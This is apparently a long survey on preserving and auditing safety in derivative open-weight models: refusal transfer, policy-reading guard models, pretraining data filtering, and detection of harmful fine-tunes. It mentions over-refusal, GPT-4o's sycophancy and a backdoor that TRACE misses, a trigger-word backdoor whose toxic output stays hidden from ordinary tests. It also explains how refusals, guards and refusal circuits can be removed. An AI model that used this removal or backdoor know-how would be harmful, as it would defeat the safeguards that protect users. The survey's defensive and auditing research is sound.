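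*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used such maps to reduce harmful tool calls, such as those that filter job applicants by neighbourhood. It fitted each map on harmless requests only and carried a direction from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. Harmful calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Performance on ordinary tool use fell by at most 2.84 points in any experiment. *PRISM* did not try this on Qwen3.5-27B, which had produced no harmful calls during tuning.

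Random directions changed the larger models' rates by no more than 1.63 points, so the translated direction seems to matter. The size of the effect is less certain, since the reduction for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. The method also requires access to the larger model, both to fit the map and to find a strength that doesn't impair ordinary tool use.

Syed tried the same kind of map between families, with less encouraging results. He fine-tuned four small models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then often put code in their answers to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a direction translated from Gemma reduced the number of such answers in Qwen from 70 to 27 out of 115. The reduction was substantial in six of the 12 source-target pairs.

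But random directions of the same size, and directions at right angles to the translated one, produced similar reductions. When Syed used each model's own direction, random controls had almost no effect in three of the four families. The translated directions may therefore have worked by disturbing the target model, without transferring anything specific. Stray code is also a different problem from complying with harmful requests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about refusals.

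Better maps between models may improve transfer. Sudakov and colleagues trained a small network to learn which layers correspond, using 42 pairings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each layer in one model corresponded to a band of several layers in the other, and the learned maps transferred interventions better than fixed layer pairings did. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) transferred a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen using a crosscoder, a network that learns features common to both models. Syed points out that this test had no random controls either. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) applies a safety direction from a language model to image generators, using only harmless prompts to fit the map.

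### Converting an adapter

A developer whose safety training is stored as a LoRA adapter may want to convert the whole adapter for a new base model. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) does this without data or training. It finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix of both base models, aligns the old directions with the new ones, and rewrites the adapter in terms of the new ones. The alignment step always has an exact solution, which pairs directions in order of strength, but it doesn't check whether the paired directions serve the same function.

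Across four tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the converted adapters improved accuracy by an average of 0.85% relative to the base models, close to the 0.98% from training new adapters. But training helped so little that there was hardly any gain to transfer. On HellaSwag, a newly trained adapter raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the converted one raised it only to 56.7%. The converted adapter did much better on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, raising the same model's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.7%, compared with 70.8% for the trained one.

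All four tests consist of science or common-sense questions, so they don't show whether an adapter that teaches refusals would still work after conversion. *LoRA-X* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) convert adapters between versions of image generators, a task even less like teaching refusals. The Phi adapter that Chen and colleagues converted made the new model perform worse than it did with no adapter, so a converted safety adapter could fail badly too.

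Xia and colleagues describe Trans-LoRA, which avoids conversion by training a new adapter on the old model's output, much as Heirloom does. This works across families but takes about as long as training the original adapter. For safety, it might also share the weakness of distillation on a teacher's responses, which made a student model safe at first but left it vulnerable to later fine-tuning.

### What each route requires

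| Route | Data | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Safety prompts and instruction data | A training run for each student | The student's weights and the teacher's token probabilities |
| Copying a direction | About 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts | One pass over the prompts, then an edit to the weights | Weights of two models with equal width |
| Translating a direction | Harmless prompts for the map, harmful ones for finding and tuning the direction | Running prompts through both models and fitting the map | Activations of both models |
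| Converting an adapter | None | About six minutes on one GPU for small models | The adapter and both base models' weights |

On-policy distillation is the only one of these routes with direct evidence that refusals can transfer between families, but it is also the most demanding. Shang and colleagues used the teacher's own safety-pretraining material as prompts, and a developer may not be able to get such material for other teachers. One teacher can serve many students, but each new version needs another distillation run. If nobody is going to fine-tune the model, ordinary safety post-training is probably enough, because it initially made the Llama students about as safe as distillation did.

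Whichever route a developer takes, the new model needs its own tests, just as a patched derivative does. The developer should also fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test that, because the SmolLM2 students looked almost equally safe until Shang and colleagues fine-tuned them this way.

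## Are safeguards that are easy to update also easy to remove?

Safety pretraining and distillation can make refusals last longer, but a company that wants to change one rule within a week needs something quicker than a training run. The quickest methods don't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the safeguard.

Safeguards can go in four main places. Whoever runs the model can screen its inputs and outputs with a separate classifier or load a detachable patch. A developer can train refusals into the weights or leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

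| Safeguard | How to change a rule | How hard it is to remove | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Edit a written policy, or retrain the classifier | Trivial: don't run it | The policy, if the operator shares it, and the classifier's verdicts |
| Detachable patch | Make a new patch and test it on each derivative | Easy: unload it or restore the old weights | A file of numbers, and its effect in tests |
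| Trained refusals | Fine-tune again and retest | Fairly easy, and later fine-tuning can do it by accident | The model's behaviour, and the training data if the developer publishes it |
| Filtered pretraining data | Filter again and repeat pretraining | Harder: someone has to teach the model the missing material | The filter, if the developer publishes it, and gaps in the model's knowledge |

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, rate three of these options in the same order. Controls on a running system need little computing power and are easy to change, but have only superficial effects. Post-training needs access to the weights and moderate to high computing power, and its effects persist. Filtering pretraining data needs the developer's whole pipeline and very high computing power, and changes the model fundamentally.

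Trained refusals look hard to update and easy to remove. A developer has to train and retest the model to change them, yet Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have used at most several hundred steps of further training to undo even safeguards designed to resist tampering. The advantage of refusals is that anyone who downloads an instruct model gets them by default, whereas an operator has to set up a separate classifier before it protects anyone.

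### A classifier that reads its policy

Classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs are often called guard models. To build a traditional one, a developer labels thousands of texts as safe or unsafe and trains the classifier on them. The classifier learns the policy behind the labels only from these examples, so if the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and another training run.

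OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative in which two guard models, fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, take a written policy along with the text to classify. The guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A video-game forum, for example, could supply a policy against posts about cheating. If it later decides to allow cheats in single-player games, a moderator adds a sentence to the policy and the guard can apply it to the next post.

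The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When launching a model, OpenAI often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the guards with other models on three tests. The last two columns give F1 scores, which are high only if a guard catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms.

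| Model | All policies judged correctly | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

For the first test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. A guard can therefore score 46.3% even if most of its individual verdicts are right. For example, a guard that judged each of five independent policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time.

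OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than these guards, so a dedicated one may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also warns that the guards can be slow and expensive to run. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine, and it sometimes runs the check in the background so that users don't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For someone who runs a one-billion-parameter Llama derivative on a laptop, even the smaller guard would be about twenty times the size of the model it screens.

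Researchers at the bank Capital One measured the delay. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, ran several guards on four A100 GPUs and averaged their F1 scores over six test sets:

| Guard | Average F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.6% | 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 90.5% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning effort | 82.0% | 63.0 |
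| AdaGuard, reasoning only on hard cases | 90.3% | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 90.3% | 3.9 |

Asking gpt-oss-safeguard to reason longer made it slower and less accurate. AdaGuard, the team's own guard, lost only one point without reasoning. The general Gemma model matched the best guards in half the time or less, so an operator may not need a specialised guard. One of the six test sets was the team's own, but leaving it out barely changes the ranking.

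### When a policy has exceptions

Editing a policy is easy, but the guard also has to apply the new text correctly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafePyramid* with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies contain independent rules. The next level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make it stricter. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

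The table shows how often gpt-oss-safeguard-120b identified exactly the rules that a conversation had broken.

| Type of policy | Average number of rules | Given the whole policy | Asked about one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The guard performed very poorly on exceptions and conditions when it had to apply the whole policy at once. It did far better when it checked one rule at a time, but that requires about 29 checks per conversation, and the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, scored 35.3% on the middle level and 12.9% on the hardest when given the whole policy.

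These tests are strict, and many operators only need to know whether a conversation broke any rule. Still, a company that adds an exception to its policy should rerun its old test cases, including those for rules it did not edit, even though checking the change may take much longer than the minute it takes to write.

A written policy is the easiest of the four safeguards to inspect, because an auditor can read it without knowing machine learning. The guard's reasoning is less dependable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. An auditor should therefore check the guard's verdicts against labelled examples, even when its explanations sound sensible.

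The guards are also derivatives, and their own safety has drifted somewhat. Fine-tuning a model to recognise unsafe text evidently doesn't ensure that it will refuse to write it. OpenAI tested the guards as chatbots, a use it advises against, and found them generally on a par with the original gpt-oss models. But on its harder tests, the smaller model's share of safe answers fell from 74.4% to 65.7% for violent wrongdoing, and the larger model's fell from 91.0% to 83.1% for self-harm instructions. Other categories improved.

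### One guard for many models

A guard works on text, so it can screen models from any family, with any number of layers. An operator can put the same guard in front of a Llama derivative and a Qwen derivative, and keep it when either model gets a new version. For the family of 72 derivatives, one policy edit could replace 18 new patches if everyone who runs a derivative uses the guard. *Granite Guardian* (2025) describes IBM's guards as designed to work with any language model.

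Guards differ in how much the operator can change. *RePolicy* (2026) classifies Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as guards with predefined safety categories, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 as one that judges text by criteria it is given. IBM supplies criteria for harms such as violence and social bias and lets users write their own, though it says custom definitions need testing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), a fine-tuned Gemma model, also accepts custom policies. It can screen both text-only models and models that take an image, so an operator who runs both kinds needs only one guard.

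Qwen3Guard has fixed categories but gives operators some choice in how strictly to filter. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so a children's service could block controversial text while a research tool allows it. One version checks each token as the model generates it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

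When several models share a guard, they are also all exposed to whatever it misses. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so it would be a poor choice for the Russian Vikhr model, or for catching the translated requests that got past Olmo's refusals. A new version of a guard may also classify content as safe or unsafe differently, so an operator who upgrades the guard needs to retest it with every model it screens.

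### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An external guard doesn't stop a person who runs the weights and doesn't want to use it. Casper and colleagues call external filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. OpenAI likewise lets developers decide whether and how to use gpt-oss-safeguard's classifications. Refusal behavior trained into the weights takes more effort to remove, but people have already published thousands of open-weight models without it.

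Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then 50 billion that included more instructional and specialised material.

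The filter has two stages. For the first, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on biological threats. A simple program then searched the pretraining data for those terms and let through every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples checked the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones.

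The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the program had flagged, which was 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of the later ones. A milder version used the classifier on the later documents and removed 4.96% of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, with no apparent loss of unrelated skills. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered field. The post-training safeguards in the comparison failed after less than a tenth as much training.

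More important for upkeep, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working under the same training. Someone who makes a derivative of a filtered model therefore doesn't have to do anything to preserve this safeguard.

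However, the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. Ten thousand training steps is also not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power, but they did not test this.

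O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a crime. For example, no developer could stop the credit-risk assistant from citing applicants' sex and religion by removing every mention of sex and religion from that data.

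### Can filtering be more precise, or more durable?

Discarding whole documents also throws away harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

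The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was around one-thirtieth. The models tested were far smaller than current ones, but if this trend continues, filtering will be more useful for the large models that matter most.

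Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, so a developer may be able to combine filtering with ordinary refusals. For medicine, this finding contradicts some earlier research suggesting that a model needs to know about harmful material to refuse it.

Removing text from the training data may not be the most durable option either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and then, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. It is still unknown whether the method works equally well for dangerous knowledge or in a much larger model.

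### Why filtering gpt-oss made little difference

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. The company reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about equally well on general tests but did not have the same reduction in biology data. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but the two models did about equally well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

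This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. A model may learn most of what a large collection of biology texts contains from only half of it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their chosen subject. They also compared models that differed only in the filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. However, gpt-oss is much closer to the models people use, and its tests covered practical laboratory problems as well as facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer carries it out. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, so outsiders can't easily tell a thorough filter from a minimal one.

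A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until a long training run ends. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may then have to retrain the model from scratch. This is expensive even for a 7B model, and even if only the filter's word list needs correcting.

Filtering too much is easier to correct than filtering too little. If the filter removes too much, the developer can teach the model the missing subject by fine-tuning, and an operator can put the relevant documents in the prompt. If it removes too little, there is no reliable way to take the knowledge out afterwards, and the developer has to rely on refusals and guards, which are easier to remove. A cautious developer will therefore prefer to filter too much.

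Another technique could make this choice less final. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer can remove before release. The developer then has two models from one training run and can offer the complete one only to trusted users.

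### Which threat does each safeguard address?

Detachable safeguards suit operators who want their models to be safe, because the operator maintains the safeguards. If the guard on a clinic's medical chatbot blocks ordinary questions about overdoses, the clinic can correct the policy the same afternoon. Easy removal also helps the clinic, which can take off a faulty guard at once. Patients who try to trick the chatbot can't turn the guard off, because they reach the model only through the clinic's website. Detachable safeguards therefore address accidents, safety drift and misuse by users when the service is run honestly.

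Casper and colleagues are concerned with someone who downloads the weights to misuse them. A guard does nothing to stop this person, and refusals do little, so their list of safeguards specific to open weights includes only those that users can't trivially disable. They still think guards are worth releasing with a model. They also accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make misuse harder.

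Many derivatives come from people who fit neither description. They mean no harm, but they fine-tune a model and publish it without ever testing its safety. Durability matters for this group even though nobody is trying to remove the safeguards. The original developer's guard doesn't come with the new weights, and the refusals may have weakened, but knowledge the original model never learned is still missing.

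The two positions conflict less if the developer sorts harms by how often the rules change. The definition of help with a biological weapon changes slowly, and the harm could be enormous, so a developer can reasonably settle the definition before pretraining. A bank's lending rules or a forum's policy on cheating may change several times a year, so a written policy suits them better. Refusals are still useful for common harms such as fraud, where the developer can't remove the knowledge but wants some protection for people who don't install a guard.

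Durable safeguards are only desirable if the developer chose well what to suppress. Ball and Hackemann warn that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship, and that the methods become more useful for this as they improve. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Perplexity and Microsoft undid much of this kind of training in DeepSeek's R1, which evidently retained a good deal of information about the censored subjects. If DeepSeek had filtered those subjects out of the pretraining data, both companies would have had to train the model on them first.

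## Can an auditor see what a safety fine-tune changed?

An auditor can read a guard model's written policy, but refusals trained into a model exist only as changes to its weights. An auditor who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one from the other to find every weight that changed, but it is much harder to work out what those changes do.

Auditors can use three kinds of evidence. In a behavioural audit, they send prompts and judge the model's answers, as in most of the tests described so far. In an internal audit, they read the weights or the activations they produce. They can also read a decision that the model states before it answers, but only if a developer trained the model to state one.

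| Evidence | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A way to send prompts, and the older model to measure change | Failures that no test prompt triggers |
| Weights | Both checkpoints, but no need to run them | Changes unlike any the auditor has examples of |
| Activations | Both checkpoints and the hardware to run them | Broad changes with no single clear trace |
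| A stated decision | A model built to state it, and access to output that users may not see | Statements that don't control the answer |

### Copying weights to locate refusals

A researcher can find out where safety training acted by copying some of the trained weights into the untrained model and checking whether the refusals transfer. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The first pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained on about 15,000 safety examples. The second was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

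They kept 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, choosing ones that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. A hybrid with all the trained weights should therefore refuse about 30 prompts per benchmark, and one with none of them about zero. The table shows how many each hybrid refused.

| Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RealSafe pair** | | | |
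| Attention layers | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| MLP layers | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| First half of the network | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Second half of the network | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| **Llama pair** | | | |
| Attention layers | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the network | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the network | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Copying the MLP layers, which process each token separately, carried over at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. This may be partly because the MLP layers are larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, they hold about four times as many weights, so copying them replaces much more of the model.

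The researchers then split the MLP layers into blocks of four and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, came first in all six searches, but in two of them they won only on a tie-break that counted safe answers other than refusals. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, no single block produced any refusals, and for the RealSafe pair on the same benchmark, five blocks tied.

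The results for half the network differed between the two model pairs. Layers 8 to 11 lie in the first half of both models, and for the Llama pair that half carried nearly all the refusals. For the RealSafe pair, the second half carried as many as the first or more. In a larger check on the RealSafe pair, with 100 harmful prompts, the second half produced 44 refusals and the first half 24. Layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference small enough to be chance.

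The blocks also interact, so an auditor can't predict what the whole fine-tune does by adding up the effects of separate blocks. In the larger check, six MLP blocks together produced 64 refusals. Adding the seventh lowered that number to 61 and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 23 to 33 out of 100. These harmless prompts were chosen to expose over-refusal, so the refusal rate for ordinary requests would be lower.

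### Removing a refusal circuit

Copying weights tests whether a part is enough to produce refusals. A researcher can test whether refusals depend on that part by ablating it, or setting its output to zero. If refusals disappear, the part may be responsible, but the researcher must also ablate random parts of the same size for comparison, because damage anywhere in a network can change its answers.

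*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to look for refusal circuits, small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals on their own. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns whether to include each neuron in the circuit. Training favours small sets of neurons that refuse harmful requests while the rest of the network, without them, complies.

They first applied it to base models, which refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. The table gives refusal rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts not used in the search, and the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench.

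| Base model | Neurons in circuit | Refusals, whole model | Refusals, circuit alone | Refusals, circuit removed | ASR, whole model | ASR, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.74% | 48.0% | 100% | 0% | 48.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 35.2% | 100% | 0% | 32.7% | 88.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75% | 15.6% | 100% | 0% | 42.1% | 88.1% |

Removing random neurons raised the attack success rate much less, so the circuits matter for refusal. The 100% figures are less informative because the search trained the circuit only on refusals. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would have scored just as well.

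The circuit changed during safety training. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse and searched for a circuit at each checkpoint, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous one. They measured the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints' circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. This overlap fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints.

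Some of that fall may be noise in the search rather than a change in the safety mechanism. When Yu and colleagues ran independent searches on a single checkpoint, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average. Random sets of this size would overlap by less than 1%, so the searches did find something in common, but two auditors could still examine the same file, find largely different circuits and both be right. An auditor who compares versions therefore needs to repeat the search on each one to avoid mistaking noise for a change in the model.

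None of this establishes whether any weights are dedicated to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues searched for separate safety subspaces, and their results give reason to doubt it. A circuit can be necessary for refusal and also serve other functions.

### Detecting harmful training from the weights

It would help an auditor with thousands of derivative models to know which ones someone had trained to comply with harmful requests, even without knowing how refusal works. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, a method that looks for such training without running the suspect model.

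The auditor first makes reference models by fine-tuning copies of the trusted original. The auditor trains some copies to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on ordinary chat, mathematics or code. Each copy's update is its weights minus the original weights. The auditor averages the updates of each kind, then takes the midpoint between the refusal average and the ordinary average as a single harmless reference.

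For an unknown derivative with update ΔW, TRACE finds the mixture of references that fits best:

ΔW ≈ aC + bN, with a and b at least 0,

where C is the harmful reference and N the harmless one. The score is

s = a / (a + b).

For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, s is 0.25. A higher score indicates that a larger share of the training examples were harmful, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of them were.

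Bao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model 190 times, using data with between 0% and 100% harmful examples. The rank correlation between the harmful share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992 for the four models. It was at least 0.96 in tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The next table shows detection performance as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. WeightWatch-SVD is a competing method that the team adapted to its own checkpoints.

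| Test | TRACE | Size of the update alone | WeightWatch-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the references | 0.911 | 0.709 | 0.586 |
| Same prompts, trained to comply or refuse | 0.988 | 0.744 | 0.566 |
| A different source of harmful data | 1.000 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| New data of every kind | 1.000 | 0.704 | 0.661 |
| Hidden backdoor | 0.232 | – | 0.456 |

The second row is especially useful because both groups of models were trained on identical harmful prompts and only the answers differed. TRACE evidently detects what the training taught, not just its topic.

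The last row shows what happens when the training resembles none of the references. The researchers trained models to give toxic answers whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger word. The attack nearly always worked with the trigger, but the models were toxic less than 1% of the time without it, so an ordinary behavioural test would miss the backdoor. TRACE did worse than chance, usually scoring the backdoored models lower than the clean ones. Adding backdoored reference models raised the AUROC to 0.721, but this helps only an auditor who already suspects this kind of attack.

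TRACE may also miss safety drift, which is a more common problem. In the SafeTune experiments, fine-tuning on harmless code removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals. TRACE includes updates from harmless code in its harmless reference, so it would probably give such a model a low score. The score indicates what someone trained the model to do, not unintended changes such as drift.

False alarms could be a problem at scale even for a good detector. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 derivatives had harmful training, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. It would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An auditor should therefore treat a high score as a reason to test a model, not as grounds for removing it from a platform.

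The method also requires preparing separate references for each original model. Bao and colleagues found that four to eight per type of training worked nearly as well as 16. The 18 bases in the earlier example would need 216 to 432 short training runs, a third of which deliberately produce harmful models. After that, scoring a new derivative takes only arithmetic.

All of this depends on having the right original weights. If an auditor subtracts Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from a derivative that was built on the base model, the difference will also reflect all of Meta's post-training, which the derivative never had. Model cards often omit the parent, so the auditor may first have to [identify it from the weights](#). To examine a developer's own safety training, the auditor needs the base model, which the developer may not have published.

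### Comparing two models' internal features

TRACE can detect only the kinds of training that the auditor has prepared for. Model diffing is more open-ended because it compares two models' activations on the same text to find any differences.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a simple method to look for what fine-tuning changed. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used the model itself to translate these average differences into words. They also amplified the differences and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

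The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated words included "Culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained to give risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

To measure how useful such clues are, the researchers gave them to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. The agent with the clues got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

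These 33 models were easy cases because each one's training examples all shared a theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Safety examples were only a small part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so this method would probably reveal little about them. The method is better suited to a derivative trained on a single subject.

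Crosscoders can separate several changes at once. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models as combinations of features from one shared list. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the direction's length shows how much that model uses the feature. If the length is 9 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the original, the fine-tuned model's share is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the feature probably comes from the fine-tuning. A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally.

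Standard crosscoders often miss small fine-tunes. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction of all the activations, and a change that affects a few rare cases contributes very little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second error term for the difference itself:

‖ (h′ − h) − (D′ − D)z ‖²,

where h and h′ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, D and D′ contain the features' directions in the two models, and z holds the strengths of the features. They reserve a fifth of the features for what the models share and exclude those from this term, so the rest have to explain the change.

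Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. They examined the three features most specific to each model, then strengthened or weakened them to see whether the model's behaviour changed. In one model trained on harmful advice, they found a feature linked to apologies, "cannot" and ethical language, and adjusting it affected refusals. The method worked about as well as Minder and colleagues' simpler one, but without an agent to question the models. It used about 200 million tokens of text per comparison, far more than an auditor would need for a few thousand test prompts.

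An auditor can also compare models from different families. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model and reports a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The comparison revealed this feature without a targeted search for copyright behavior. The paper suggests that a similar comparison might have exposed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release. This is speculation, but the sycophancy is a good example of a change that an auditor would want to find without knowing what to look for.

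The crosscoder in that work reserves some features for each model. In a simulation where the researchers knew the real differences, this design found more of them but generally also produced more false ones, in which a concept that both models shared appeared to belong to only one. The researchers consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a real difference can be worse than having an extra one to check. An auditor still has to check each difference by changing the feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

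### Models that state their decision

A developer could make an auditor's work easier by building a model whose safety decision is visible from the start. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) inserts a bottleneck halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The bottleneck contains a safety bit, which is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for an unsafe one, and other bits that mostly affect wording.

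They first trained the new part to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. Then they trained the later layers on pairs of examples with the same prompt. The target response was a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. Because the inputs in each pair differed only in the bit, the model had to learn to follow it. The table shows the results on XSTest.

| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
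|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Safety bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Safety bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Safety bit chosen by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting the bit by hand directly tests whether it controls the answer. Setting it to 0 always produced a refusal, while setting it to 1 restored roughly the original behaviour. The model still refused 39% of the unsafe prompts with the bit at 1, so the rest of the network can refuse even when the bit is set to allow an answer.

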